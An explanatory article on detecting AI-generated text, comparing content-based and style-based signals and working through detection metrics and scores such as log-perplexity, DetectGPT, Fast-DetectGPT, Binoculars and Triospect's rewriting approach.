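# Content versus style in the detection of AI-generated text

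## What content and expression mean, and how a detector is judged

AI-generated text detection means judging, usually from the text alone, whether a person or a large language model wrote it. A large language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by predicting one word or word fragment, called a token, after another. Most detectors return a score, and a high score means that the text resembles machine writing. A machine-written text may differ from a human one in what it conveys, such as the events in a story or the arguments in an essay, or in its wording, and a detector can use either kind of difference as evidence. Researchers disagree about which kind identifies AI text better, and about which still does so after someone rewords the text.

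Bao, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, illustrate the difference with a three-sentence story. Jane is walking through a park when she spots a small puppy "wandering aimlessly". She picks it up, reads the tag on its collar and takes it to the address, and the owner is grateful. When they told a language model to simplify the story and preserve its meaning, it returned one sentence, saying roughly that Jane found a puppy and used its collar tag to return it to a grateful owner. An instruction to keep the language but replace the main points with a generic topic produced a story about Alex, who is "strolling through the garden" and notices a tiny kitten "meandering without direction". Alex scoops it up, checks the tag and brings it to the right place, where the caretaker is thankful.

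The one-sentence version keeps what happened and drops the build-up and description. The kitten version follows the original almost clause for clause but changes the details. It separates content from expression less cleanly than it seems to, because much of the vocabulary has changed (walking became strolling) and the whole plot remains: somebody finds a stray animal, reads its tag and takes it home.

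Content, then, is what a text conveys: its events, claims and ideas, and the relations among them. Expression is how the text puts that content into words, through vocabulary, grammar, tone and sentence patterns; "style" is a synonym. Linguists draw a similar line between semantics and grammar, mostly within single sentences. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, extend it to whole texts. Their definition of content takes in causal, temporal and contrastive links between events, and also intentions, viewpoints and themes, all of which may exist before anyone has found words for them. They write a text T as a composition of content C and expression E:

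T = C ∘ E

A fully AI-written text is C_M ∘ E_M and a fully human one is C_H ∘ E_H, where C is content, E is expression, M is machine and H is human. The symbol ∘ is only shorthand for "put into these words". Nobody has a procedure that splits a text exactly into C and E, and the same researchers concede that their rewriting prompts do it imperfectly.

Papers differ on whether organisation is content or expression. *Triospect* lists the organisation of discourse under expression. *Beyond the Final Actor* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a "creator", who supplies the basic elements and the logical flow, from an "editor", who controls the wording, so it treats organisation as content. If a model reorders the paragraphs of a student's essay, it has changed the essay's expression under the first definition and its content under the second.

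### Content is more than topic

Two essays on the same topic can have little content in common. For example, one student writing about school uniforms might work out what a blazer costs a family with three children, while another argues from freedom of expression. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) accordingly treats a text as fully AI-generated when a person supplied only a topic or a writing direction and the model determined both the organisation of the content and the wording.

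The distinction matters when designing tests. If the human texts in a test were about football and the AI texts about gardening, a classifier could do well by spotting gardening. Bao and colleagues therefore generated their AI texts from the titles or prompts of the human ones. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) had a model infer the premise of each of 10,272 published short stories, then gave that premise to five other models. Pairing texts this way keeps the topic roughly constant, so the human and AI versions differ in what they say about it and how they word it.

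Some tests keep more than the topic constant. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) instructed their models to mirror the substance and argument structure of a human passage without copying its language. Much of the content in their "AI-generated" texts therefore comes from the human originals, so a detector that does well on them probably relies mostly on wording.

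### Four kinds of authorship

If content and wording can each come from a person or a machine, there are four combinations.

| Kind of text | Content | Wording | Typical origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human throughout | Human | Human | Unaided writing |
| Polished | Human | AI | A person's draft, reworded by a model |
| Humanized | AI | Human-like | An AI draft, reworked to read as if a person wrote it |
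| AI throughout | AI | AI | A model's answer to a title or prompt |

"Human-like" in the third row describes how the text reads. A person may have reworded it, but often a commercial tool or another model told to imitate human prose has done so.

Bao and colleagues define three levels of strictness for this scheme, and the right one depends on who is using the detector. The strictest rule flags everything except text that is human throughout. The middle rule flags the two kinds with AI content but lets polished text pass. The loosest flags only text that is AI throughout.

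A writing teacher wants the strict one. The exercise tests wording as well as ideas, so a student who has AI polish the draft skips part of the exercise.

A journal editor worries mainly about content. The rules in *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) let authors polish their language with a model, in a tier for uses that add no new intellectual content, but forbid them to present AI-generated hypotheses, analyses or conclusions as human work. Extensive copy editing, however, falls into an intermediate tier that calls for oversight and disclosure, and the publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* also says that authors should declare AI-assisted copy editing. Li and colleagues add that academic policies often prohibit humanizing a text to get past a detector. An editor who applies such rules has to tell polished text from humanized text, and a detector that only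 labels text "human" or "AI" cannot make that distinction. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detection system for scientific papers, has a separate three-way version because its two-way detectors could not separate polished human text from AI-generated text.

The news reader is harder to place among the four kinds. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries. Only 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, against 62% for news made entirely by people. Far more, 55%, were comfortable with AI helping with spelling and grammar, which fits the idea that readers mind AI content more than AI wording. But only 30% were comfortable with AI rewriting an article for different audiences, which largely changes expression. Readers seem to object to a large role for AI as well as to AI content, and the four kinds do not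 capture the size of that role.

The scheme is also too simple for much real writing, in which a person and a model take turns drafting, cutting and revising the same text. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, recorded such sessions and traced each token to the person, the model or a mixture of the two. Under the most common definition they formalise, a document counts as AI-generated when its share of AI tokens reaches a threshold, but many datasets come without a stated threshold. A document with 40% AI tokens would count as AI-generated at a threshold of 25% but not at 50%. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* also uses the phrase "content-based detection" to mean flagging AI-written sentences whose content breaks a policy, which is a separate question from what evidence shows that text is AI-written.

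### How a detector arrives at a score

A zero-shot detector uses a language model that nobody trained for detection. It runs the text through this scoring model, gets the probability of each token and reduces the probabilities to one number. That number may be the average surprise per token or a more refined measure, such as the conditional probability curvature that Fast-DetectGPT computes. If the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold, the detector labels the text AI-generated. The method relies on models' tendency to write less surprising prose than people do, since their training favours common patterns. Tufts, Zhao and Li (2024), in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, note that such detectors need no training for the task beyond, in some cases, calibrating a threshold. The scoring model need not be the model that wrote the text,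 which helps because in practice nobody knows which model that was. However, the single number doesn't separate content from style, because unusual events and unusual wording can both raise the average surprise.

A supervised detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled as human or machine-made to tell the two apart. RADAR, a supervised detector that appears in many comparisons, trains against paraphrased text to resist rewording. The classifier will use whatever separates the two groups, such as word choice, punctuation, subject matter or an accident of how the developers gathered the data. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, warn that such classifiers may learn cues peculiar to one dataset or one generating model and then do worse elsewhere. Developers can also restrict what the classifier receives. Russell and colleagues trained one only on answers to questions about each story's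 plot, characters and handling of time. Whether either design detects content or style therefore depends on its input.

(Watermarking, in which the owner of a model plants a hidden statistical pattern in its output, is a separate technique. It works only if the owner cooperates.)

### Reading the accuracy figures

Suppose a detector scores 100 human texts and 100 AI texts on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the human texts, 95 score 20 and five score 90, perhaps because their prose is very formulaic. Of the AI texts, 90 score 60 and ten score 95.

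AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With 100 AI texts and 100 human texts, there are 10,000 pairs. The ten top-scoring AI texts each outscore all 100 human texts, which accounts for 1,000 pairs, and the other 90 each outscore 95 human texts, which accounts for 8,550. The AUROC is therefore 9,550 out of 10,000, or 0.955, which looks excellent.

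Suppose a school will accept false accusations against at most 1% of human texts. The threshold has to be above 90, because any lower threshold flags all five formulaic writers. Only ten AI texts score above 90, so the true positive rate (TPR), the share of AI texts caught, is 10% at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. If the school accepted 5%, the threshold could drop to 60 and the detector would catch every AI text. AUROC is the same in both cases because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no school would use.

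Real detectors show the same gap. Tufts and colleagues report a detector that had an AUROC of 0.89 on one task but caught fewer than 20% of the AI texts at 1% FPR. Perrone and Romano ran Fast-DetectGPT on human texts that a model had reworded. Its AUROC was 0.874, but it caught 30.8% of them at 1% FPR.

Studies permit different false positive rates, so their catch rates are often not comparable. Bao and colleagues used 5% in 2025 and 1% in *Triospect*. Jabarian and Imas treat 0.5% as a strict cap, and *SnapJudge* selected its three-way detectors at 0.005%, or one false alarm in 20,000. Among 1,000 honest students, a 5% rate means 50 false accusations and a 0.5% rate means five.

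Macro-F1 measures the quality of a detector's verdicts at one chosen threshold. For each class, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of texts given that label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of texts in the class that get the label). Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. In the example, it is about 0.98 with the threshold at 60 and about 0.44 with the threshold above 90. Macro-F1 is useful when one class is much larger than the other. *StoryScope* has five AI stories for every human one, so a detector that labeled every story AI would be right 83% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.45 because its F1 on the human class would be zero.

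No measure can resolve a disagreement about which texts a detector should catch. Perrone and Romano count human text that a model has reworded as something to catch, so a detector that labels it human is wrong. Under the middle rule of Bao and colleagues, the same text counts as human, so the detector is right.

### Measuring content

Researchers have measured content in at least three ways. Bao and colleagues have a language model restate a text plainly, then run an ordinary zero-shot detector on the restatement, reasoning that any remaining signs of machine writing must come from the ideas. Russell and colleagues ask the same questions about each story, such as how often the narrative jumps across time on a scale from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues similarly map the rhetorical relations between clauses. A third method compares meaning vectors, which are lists of numbers that a model computes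 so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. *Triospect* uses them to check how much of a text's meaning survives a rewrite. The distance between two versions' vectors doesn't by itself show who wrote either version.

These methods can disagree. Questions about plot would get nearly the same answers for the puppy story and the kitten story, because both run in chronological order and in both the finder's own choice settles the outcome. By that measure, their content is almost identical. But their meaning vectors should differ, because the animal, place and people are different.

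The dispute has at least three sides. Bao and colleagues hypothesise that content is the essential feature, because rewording mostly leaves it unchanged. The case for style is that wording gives the stronger signal as long as nobody disguises it. Russell and colleagues largely agree, though they call AI style "increasingly fleeting". A third possibility is that content and wording cannot be separated cleanly enough for either side to be right. Bao and colleagues accept this for poetry, where changing the wording can change the meaning.

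## How probability and curvature scores work

Researchers looking for machine-generated content and those looking for machine-generated wording often both start with the probabilities that a scoring model assigns to a text's tokens. They differ in which version of the text they score and which model they use to score it.

### From token probabilities to log-perplexity

Given the beginning of a text, a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the text so far is "President", and the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. The probabilities of the other tokens total 0.28. To generate text, a program picks one token, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

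A detector runs the model on a text that already exists. At each position it looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next, so if the text is "President Donald", the figure for the second token is 0.11. One pass over the text yields the figures for every position. Their product is the probability of the whole text, which is inconveniently small for anything longer than a sentence, so detectors add logarithms instead:

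log p(x) = log p(x₁ | c₁) + log p(x₂ | c₂) + … + log p(xₙ | cₙ)

Here x is the text, n is its number of tokens, xⱼ is the token at position j, cⱼ is everything before that position, and p(xⱼ | cⱼ) is the probability that the scoring model gives xⱼ in that context. Logarithms are natural. The surprise of a token is minus its log probability, so it is never negative. "Joe" has a surprise of 0.99 and "Donald" 2.21, and a token with probability 1 would have a surprise of 0.

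Log-perplexity is the average surprise per token:

log-perplexity = −log p(x) / n

Perplexity is e raised to the average negative natural-log probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a random choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Log-rank uses only the order of the probabilities. At each position, the detector ranks the vocabulary from most to least probable and takes the logarithm of the actual token's rank. It then averages these logarithms over the text. The most probable token has rank 1 and contributes zero. Log-rank and surprise diverge when the model is very unsure. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a surprise of 3.0, but it may still be the model's top choice, in which case its log-rank is zero, the same as for a perfectly predictable token.

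*GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) shows readers how highly a language model ranked each word in a text among its predictions. It colours a word green if it was in the model's top ten, yellow if it was in the top 100, red if it was in the top 1,000 and purple if it ranked lower. Human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as texts generated by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Student volunteers correctly judged whether texts were real or fake 54% of the time without the colours and 72% of the time with them. In a small automatic test, ranks also detected generated text better than raw probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.71.

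### Why machine text tends to be less surprising

Part of the explanation is that training favours common patterns. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add in *Fast-DetectGPT* that the model learns the collective habits of many writers, while each person writes with particular meanings and intentions in mind.

If a program drew each token strictly in proportion to its probability, it would pick a token with a probability of 1% about 1% of the time, so unlikely tokens would accumulate. Most programs avoid this by favouring the likelier tokens. One way is to lower the temperature, a setting T that raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become roughly 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. Another way, called top-p sampling, excludes the least likely tokens.

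Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, measured how much this matters. They took 2,000 human texts and had a small Llama model write counterparts to each under 37 sampling settings. The human texts had an average perplexity of 14.3. Machine text had a perplexity of 2.6 at a temperature of 0.5 and 11.1 at 0.9, but 38.1 at a temperature of 1, where the program samples from the model's unaltered probabilities. So machine text was less surprising than human text only when the program leaned towards likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.1, the AUROC of Binoculars, a detector described below, fell to 0.02, which means that it ranked nearly every human text as more machine-like than nearly every machine text. (Text sampled at still higher temperatures is often nonsense, so few people would want to use it.)

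Chat models are also predictable because of alignment tuning, the later training that teaches them to follow instructions and give answers people like. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effective number of next-token choices open to a model and found that alignment tuning cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens left, the sampling settings make much less difference. This probably explains why low surprise remained a useful sign once most machine text came from chat models. Basani and Chen (2025), in *DivEye at PAN 2025*, used GPT-2 to score 200 human essays and 200 GPT-4-Turbo essays on matched topics. The GPT-4-Turbo essays had lower average surprise, and their surprise varied less from token to token.

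Generated text has low surprise because of how people currently build and run language models. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a 2008 study found the opposite pattern in the generated text of its day, and they attribute the reversal to better language models.

### DetectGPT: comparing a text with its near neighbours

A raw average can mislead because some subjects are more predictable than others. A recipe, for example, may have low log-perplexity whoever wrote it. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing each text with slightly altered versions of itself instead of with a fixed standard. They hypothesised that small changes will usually make a model's text less probable under that model, because the model had already produced likely wording, but could make a person's text either more or less probable.

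DetectGPT works as follows:

1. Hide random two-word spans until about 15% of the words are gone.
2. Have a second model, T5, fill the gaps. Repeat this to get around 100 altered versions.
3. Compute the log probability of the original and of every altered version under the scoring model.
4. Subtract the average for the altered versions from the figure for the original, and divide by a measure of how much the altered versions vary.

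A large positive result suggests that the model wrote the text. For human text the result tends towards zero.

The word "curvature" comes from calculus. The top of a hill is higher than the average height of the ground nearby, and the more sharply the hill curves, the bigger the difference. Mitchell and colleagues treat each T5 rewrite as a small step in a space of meanings. They show that the drop in log probability then approximates the downward curvature of the log-probability function, averaged over directions (formally, it is proportional to minus the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives). The derivation assumes that steps in opposite directions are equally likely, which may not be true of T5's rewrites. Even if it isn't, the detector can work as long as machine text loses more probability than human text when T5 alters it.

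Step 2 complicates the dispute over content and style because DetectGPT averages over changes to both. T5 might replace "small puppy" with "little dog", which changes the wording, or with "leather wallet", which changes the story.

It is also slow. Changing one word alters the context of every later word, so the scoring model has to process each of the 100 versions from scratch.

### Fast-DetectGPT and the curvature formula

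Bao and colleagues removed most of that computation by leaving the text unchanged. At each position, Fast-DetectGPT identifies which tokens a model might have put there, given the original text up to that point, and how probable each one is. It never assembles these alternatives into a new text, so the context stays the same and one pass of the scoring model is enough. A set of runs that took DetectGPT about 22 hours took Fast-DetectGPT about four minutes, which is roughly 340 times faster.

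The result is the conditional probability curvature:

d(x) = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

- x is the text, and log p(x) is its log probability under the scoring model p, as defined above.
- q is the sampling model, which supplies the alternative tokens. It can be the same model as p.
- μ is the expected log probability if q chose a token at every position, always given the original context.
- σ is the standard deviation of that log probability, meaning how far it would typically stray from μ by chance.

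The original implementation estimated μ and σ by drawing 10,000 alternatives at each position, but both can also come from exact sums. With v standing for any token in the vocabulary,

μ = Σⱼ Σᵥ q(v | cⱼ) · log p(v | cⱼ)

At each position, this calculation multiplies the log probability of every possible token by the chance that q would pick it, then adds up the products. It then adds the totals from all positions. Because the draws at different positions are independent, σ² is also the sum of the variances at each position.

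A positive score means that the text's tokens are more probable than the sampling model's choices would be on average. In the experiments reported in *Fast-DetectGPT*, machine text typically scored around 3 and human text around 0. (The two papers use opposite signs for the same shape. Mitchell and colleagues say that machine text lies in regions of negative curvature, and Bao and colleagues call it positive.)

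If p and q are the same model, −μ is the total entropy of the model's predictions, which is the total surprise expected if each token were drawn from those predictions. The numerator is then expected surprise minus observed surprise. *When Less is More* (Han, Xu and Cai, 2026) uses this difference per token, without dividing by σ, and gets almost the same accuracy. It interprets the difference using the concept of a typical sequence from information theory, which is a sequence whose average surprise is close to the entropy of its source. In this interpretation, AI text is further from typical than human text, which stays fairly close.

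### A worked example

Suppose that p and q are the same model, and that at every position in a 100-token text it allows only three options, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Real predictions vary by position, but the arithmetic is the same.

The log probabilities of the three options are about −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. The expected value at one position is

0.7 × (−0.357) + 0.2 × (−1.609) + 0.1 × (−2.303) ≈ −0.802

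so over 100 positions μ is about −80.2. The variance at one position is about 0.494. Over 100 positions it is 49.4, and σ is the square root of that, about 7.03.

Now take a text that uses the likeliest token 80 times, the middle one 15 times and the least likely one 5 times. Its log probability is

80 × (−0.357) + 15 × (−1.609) + 5 × (−2.303) ≈ −64.2

and its curvature is (−64.2 + 80.2) / 7.03, or about +2.3. A text that uses the three tokens 60, 25 and 15 times has a log probability of about −96.2 and a curvature of about −2.3. The table adds a text that matches the model's proportions exactly. Its last column gives the ratio that Binoculars would compute if it used a single model.

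| Uses of the 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 tokens | Log-perplexity | Log-rank | Curvature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15, 5 | 0.64 | 0.16 | +2.3 | 0.80 |
| 70, 20, 10 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 60, 25, 15 | 0.96 | 0.34 | −2.3 | 1.20 |

Ten tokens out of 100 are enough to move the curvature from 0 to 2.3 or −2.3. Extending the 80-15-5 text to 200 tokens in the same proportions would double the numerator but increase σ only by a factor of √2, so the curvature would rise to 3.2. This fits the finding in *Fast-DetectGPT* that accuracy improves with longer passages.

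The middle row also shows that the score does not directly measure whether a machine wrote the text. A program that sampled from the model's exact probabilities would score about 0 on average, as the human texts did. A text scores near 3 only if its tokens are more likely, on the whole, than tokens sampled from the model would be.

### Binoculars: a ratio in place of a difference

In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (2024), Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues arrived at a similar score from what they call the capybara problem. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A passage about "Dr. Capy Cosmos" is unsurprising given that request, but a detector has only the passage, and few texts mention capybaras and astrophysics together. The scoring model gave the passage a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a detector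 relying on log-perplexity would have classified it as human.

Binoculars divides the surprise of the text by the surprise that a machine's own choices would have caused in the same contexts. It uses two closely related models, an "observer" that measures surprise and a "performer" that supplies predictions. The numerator is the observer's log-perplexity on the text. The denominator, called the cross-perplexity, is the average surprise that the performer's predictions cause the observer. In the notation used above, with p as the observer and q as the performer,

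B(x) = log p(x) / μ

Fast-DetectGPT subtracts μ from log p(x), and Binoculars divides by it. Both quantities are negative, so the ratio is positive. A low ratio means the text is less surprising than the performer's choices would have been, which indicates machine text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the detector's threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly labelled it as machine-written. *MOSAIC* (2024), which proposes a related detector that uses several models, also notes that the two scores are very similar. It describes Fast-DetectGPT as using a sampled estimate of the quantity that Binoculars computes directly, plus a normalising term.

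Dividing by μ helps because an odd subject tends to leave the model unsure of what comes next, which raises the expected surprise and makes a high observed surprise count for less. But the detector still has to estimate the expected surprise without seeing the prompt. Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* by having a model continue the same human openings with and without a written instruction. With the instruction, the surprise of the machine text stayed about the same but the expected surprise fell, so the gap that Fast-DetectGPT measures shrank. The Binoculars scores of machine text also moved towards those of human text. The ratio that Hans and colleagues present as a solution to the capybara problem clearly helps with the original example, but Wang and colleagues' results suggest that it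 is only a partial solution. This matters because nearly everyone who uses a chat model gives it instructions.

Averaging also hides where in the text the surprise occurs. Wang and colleagues propose measuring how sharply the model's uncertainty rises and falls along the text, and they find sharper changes in machine writing. Basani and Chen found more variation in human essays, but both findings could be true of the same essay because they measure different things. Basani and Chen measured the surprise of the tokens the writer actually used, while Wang and colleagues measure the model's uncertainty before each token and adjust for its average level.

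### One number for ideas and phrases

Average surprise, the curvature scores and the Binoculars ratio don't separate unusual ideas from unusual wording. In the puppy story, when Jane returns the puppy and the text reads "The owner was", most models would give a high probability to "grateful" or a similar word. Suppose one writer continues with "furious" and another with "beholden". "Furious" changes what happens in the story, while "beholden" keeps the event and describes it with an unusual word. If the scoring model gives both words a probability of 0.001, each adds 6.9 to the text's total surprise.

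Subtracting μ makes no difference here, because the expected surprise at that position and the position's contribution to σ depend only on the preceding words, which are the same in both versions. The complete texts would not score exactly alike, since the later tokens would follow different contexts. But a reader can't tell from the final score which kind of surprise produced it. In the worked example, the ten extra unlikely tokens in the 60-25-15 text could all be plot twists or all be odd adjectives.

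Bao and colleagues make this point about perplexity in *Decoupling Content and Expression*, and add that altered wording easily deceives detectors based on it. If someone uses a tool to swap a few common words for rarer ones, perplexity rises and the text looks more human, although every idea in it still came from a model. The capybara passage shows that content can also mislead these detectors, because an unusual idea from the person who wrote the prompt made the machine's sentences look human.

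One response is to change the text before scoring it, as Bao and colleagues do with their plain restatements. The other is to change the scoring model instead, so that its scores depend more on wording.

### Training the scoring model to prefer machine phrasing

*Imitate Before Detect* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) takes the second approach. It aims to detect human text that a model has revised, which ordinary curvature scores can miss for two reasons. First, much of the content comes from a person, including specialist terms and details that no model would have predicted, so the text looks human. Second, the words that most clearly mark a model's style can also make the text look human. GPT-4 often uses "delve into", "intricate" and "commendable", but an older scoring model trained on general text may give these words low probability.

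Their remedy was to retrain the scoring model on pairs of texts with the same content. They collected 500 paragraphs published on the internet before 2019, early enough to be confident that people had written them, and had GPT-3.5 polish each one. They then adjusted a scoring model, GPT-Neo, to prefer the polished version in each pair. The method was direct preference optimisation, which developers normally use to make chatbots favour the answers that people like. For a machine-polished text m and its human original h, training increases the average value of

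log s( β · [ log (p(m) / r(m)) − log (p(h) / r(h)) ] )

Here p is the model in training, r is a frozen copy of the model from before training, β is a constant that controls how strongly changes count, and s is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The ratio p(m) / r(m) is how much more probable training has made the polished version, and p(h) / r(h) is the same for the original. Training rewards only the difference between the two terms. Making "puppy" more probable gains little if both versions mention a puppy, because both terms rise by a similar amount. But if the polished version uses "delve" where the original used "explore", making "delve" more probable increases the difference. The model should therefore learn mostly about wording, provided that GPT-3.5 did not change the content.

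After training, the detector computes the same curvature formula with the retrained model. Chen and colleagues call the result the style-conditional probability curvature.

The 100-token example shows how this can reverse a verdict. Suppose the 60-25-15 text is a human draft polished by a machine, and its 15 least likely tokens are words like "delve". Suppose retraining then swaps the probabilities of the least and most likely tokens at those 15 positions, so that "delve" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 and "explore" falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Each position still has the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so μ and σ stay the same. But 75 of the text's tokens now have a probability of 0.7, up from 60, so its log probability rises from −96.2 to −67.0 and its curvature from −2.3 to +1.9. If the text had used "explore" at those positions, retraining would have lowered its score.

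The training took under four minutes on one graphics card and raised the average AUROC on text polished by GPT-3.5 from Fast-DetectGPT's 0.79 to 0.95. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the AUROC to 0.65, even with three times as much data. This suggests that the gain depends on learning from the contrast within each pair, not just on training on more examples.

Because of this training, the detector is no longer zero-shot, and Bao and colleagues class it as supervised in *Triospect*. It still returns a single number for the whole text. An unexpected event in the text lowers log p(x) under the retrained model too, and a person who happens to write the way GPT-3.5 polishes will get a higher score for doing so.

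## The case for content: scoring a text after its wording is stripped away

Bao and colleagues changed the text instead of the scoring model because they expected people who disguise AI text to change its wording but not its ideas.

### Why ideas should outlast wording

Suppose a student has a chatbot write an essay on school uniforms and wants to get it past a detector. The student can swap in synonyms, break up long sentences or paste the essay into a humanizing tool. But the essay still has to answer the teacher's question, so its claims and reasons will probably stay much the same. In the notation T = C ∘ E, the chatbot's essay is C_M ∘ E_M. A humanizing tool turns it into C_M ∘ E′_M, where E′_M is altered machine expression, and a person who rewords it thoroughly turns it into C_M ∘ E_H. All three versions share the content C_M, so a detector that could measure C_M directly would give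 them the same score, and rewording would not help the student.

Detecting AI-generated text by its content works only if rewording leaves that content nearly unchanged. Machine content must also differ measurably from human content, or even a score that stays stable under rewording won't distinguish the two.

Bao and colleagues illustrate the stability of content by rewriting the sentence "the sun rises in the east" as academic prose, as news and as verse about a "golden orb". The core idea stays the same in all three. However, the news version adds that the sunrise starts another predictable day for local residents, so the change of style also introduced some new content.

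In *Triospect*, Bao and colleagues tried to measure this stability by comparing AI texts with their humanized versions. They scored each pair on the similarity of their meaning vectors and on how many part-of-speech sequences (such as adjective, noun, verb) they shared, which reflects grammar. The standard deviation was 23.1% of the mean for the grammar scores and 6.1% for the meaning scores. Bao and colleagues conclude that content stays largely stable while grammar changes. But a small spread shows only that the humanized texts kept similar amounts of meaning, whether high or low. They also acknowledge that one of their humanizing methods, in which a model mimics a human reference text, may introduce fabricated content.

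Li and colleagues provide more direct evidence from their map of rhetorical relations. They counted how often each text used relations such as elaboration and contrast, then compared the counts using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical proportions. Humanized AI texts had an average similarity of 0.95 to the AI originals and 0.86 to human texts from the same source. The gap was much smaller for human drafts that a model had polished, which averaged 0.92 against the human originals and 0.89 against AI texts. Rhetorical organisation seems to survive rewording fairly well. But this supports the stability of content only if organisation counts as content, as it does for Li and colleagues but not in *Triospect*.

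A determined student could change the ideas too. Bao and colleagues think this is much harder than changing the wording, partly because coherent content requires an understanding of the world that they believed language models lacked, and partly because changing the ideas may damage the essay's logic. A student who replaces the chatbot's arguments with better ones has also done much of the assignment. The point about logic seems more durable than the point about understanding, which weakens as models improve. The 2025 experiments showed signs of this, as GPT-4o's texts were closer to human ones than those of the five other models.

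If the argument is right, scoring content should also help honest writers. People who write in a second language may use wording that a detector mistakes for a machine's, and a content score should be less sensitive to that wording. So far the benefit is tiny: on texts by non-native English writers, Bao and colleagues raised the AUROC of Binoculars from 0.497 to 0.521 by scoring content instead of the original text, still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

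### Why a machine's ideas might look different

*Triospect* attributes the difference to meaning: human texts carry rich, specific meanings, while AI texts tend to be simpler and lack vivid details. Different meanings call for different words, even in the plainest prose, so some of the difference should remain after a rewrite.

Bao and colleagues do not test this explanation directly, but other researchers have noticed the same contrast. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) compares human and machine writing in 16 datasets and nine languages. The human texts contained more concrete numbers, exact places and dates, and names of people and institutions, while the machine texts were generic, with little supporting detail. The expert readers in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) described AI writing as "safe" and unsurprising. They associated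 unusual or context-specific names, including real brands, with human authors.

The school-uniform essays show how specificity could affect a score. One student's argument, restated plainly, might be "A blazer costs £45, and a family with three children needs three of them." A chatbot's might be "Uniforms can be expensive for some families." Neither sentence has much style, but "£45" would probably be harder for a scoring model to predict than anything in the chatbot's version, so the student's argument would look less machine-like.

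This explanation is in some tension with the method, because a plain restatement also removes detail. The simplified puppy story keeps the collar tag but loses the description. If specific detail identifies human texts, the useful details must mostly be facts that the story or argument depends on, since the restatement removes vivid description first.

### Rewriting the text

*Triospect* starts with two rewrites of each text, like those of the puppy story: a simplified one to preserve content and one on a generic topic to preserve expression. In an ideal case the results would be

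T_c = C ∘ E₀ and T_e = C₀ ∘ E

where E₀ is a uniform plain style and C₀ is uniform generic content. An existing detector then scores the rewrites as it would any other text. Most of the experiments use the conditional probability curvature of Fast-DetectGPT or the Binoculars ratio.

The same language model rewrites every text, so they all come out in roughly the same style. This should make all of them look machine-made, but if E₀ really is the same for all of them, any remaining difference between the scores of human and AI texts must come from C.

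Some older detectors also ask a model to rephrase a text, but they then measure how far the result is from the original, as *Learn-to-Distance* (2026) explains. Rephrasing tends to change human text more, because AI text is already close to what the model would write. These detectors therefore depend on the original wording, while the content score in *Triospect* depends only on the rewrite.

Bao and colleagues considered other ways to represent content, such as vectors and knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. They chose ordinary text because people can read it and existing detectors can score it.

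They tried three prompts for each kind of rewrite:

| To preserve content | To preserve expression |
|---|---|
| Summarise the main ideas | List representative phrases |
| Outline the main points | Replace key ideas with placeholders |
| **Simplify the text** | **Replace the main points with a generic topic** |

The prompts in bold worked best. Bao and colleagues had already found in 2025 that simplifying a text worked better than outlining it, and they attribute this to the detail that outlines and lists lose. The puppy story doesn't illustrate this well, since its five-point outline is longer than its one-sentence simplification. The exact wording of the prompts matters much less. When GPT-4o rephrased the two best prompts five times each, the AUROC stayed within 0.009 of its original value.

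The choice of rewriting model matters more. In the 2025 experiments, replacing GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5 greatly reduced accuracy, and Bao and colleagues concluded that the method needs a strong language model. Most of the later *Triospect* experiments, however, use Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card. On Humanize-16K, a benchmark of human, AI and humanized texts, it gave an AUROC of 0.901, against 0.909 for GPT-4o. Qwen3-4B did better than GPT-3.5 and also better than DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, so size alone does not determine how well a model does this job.

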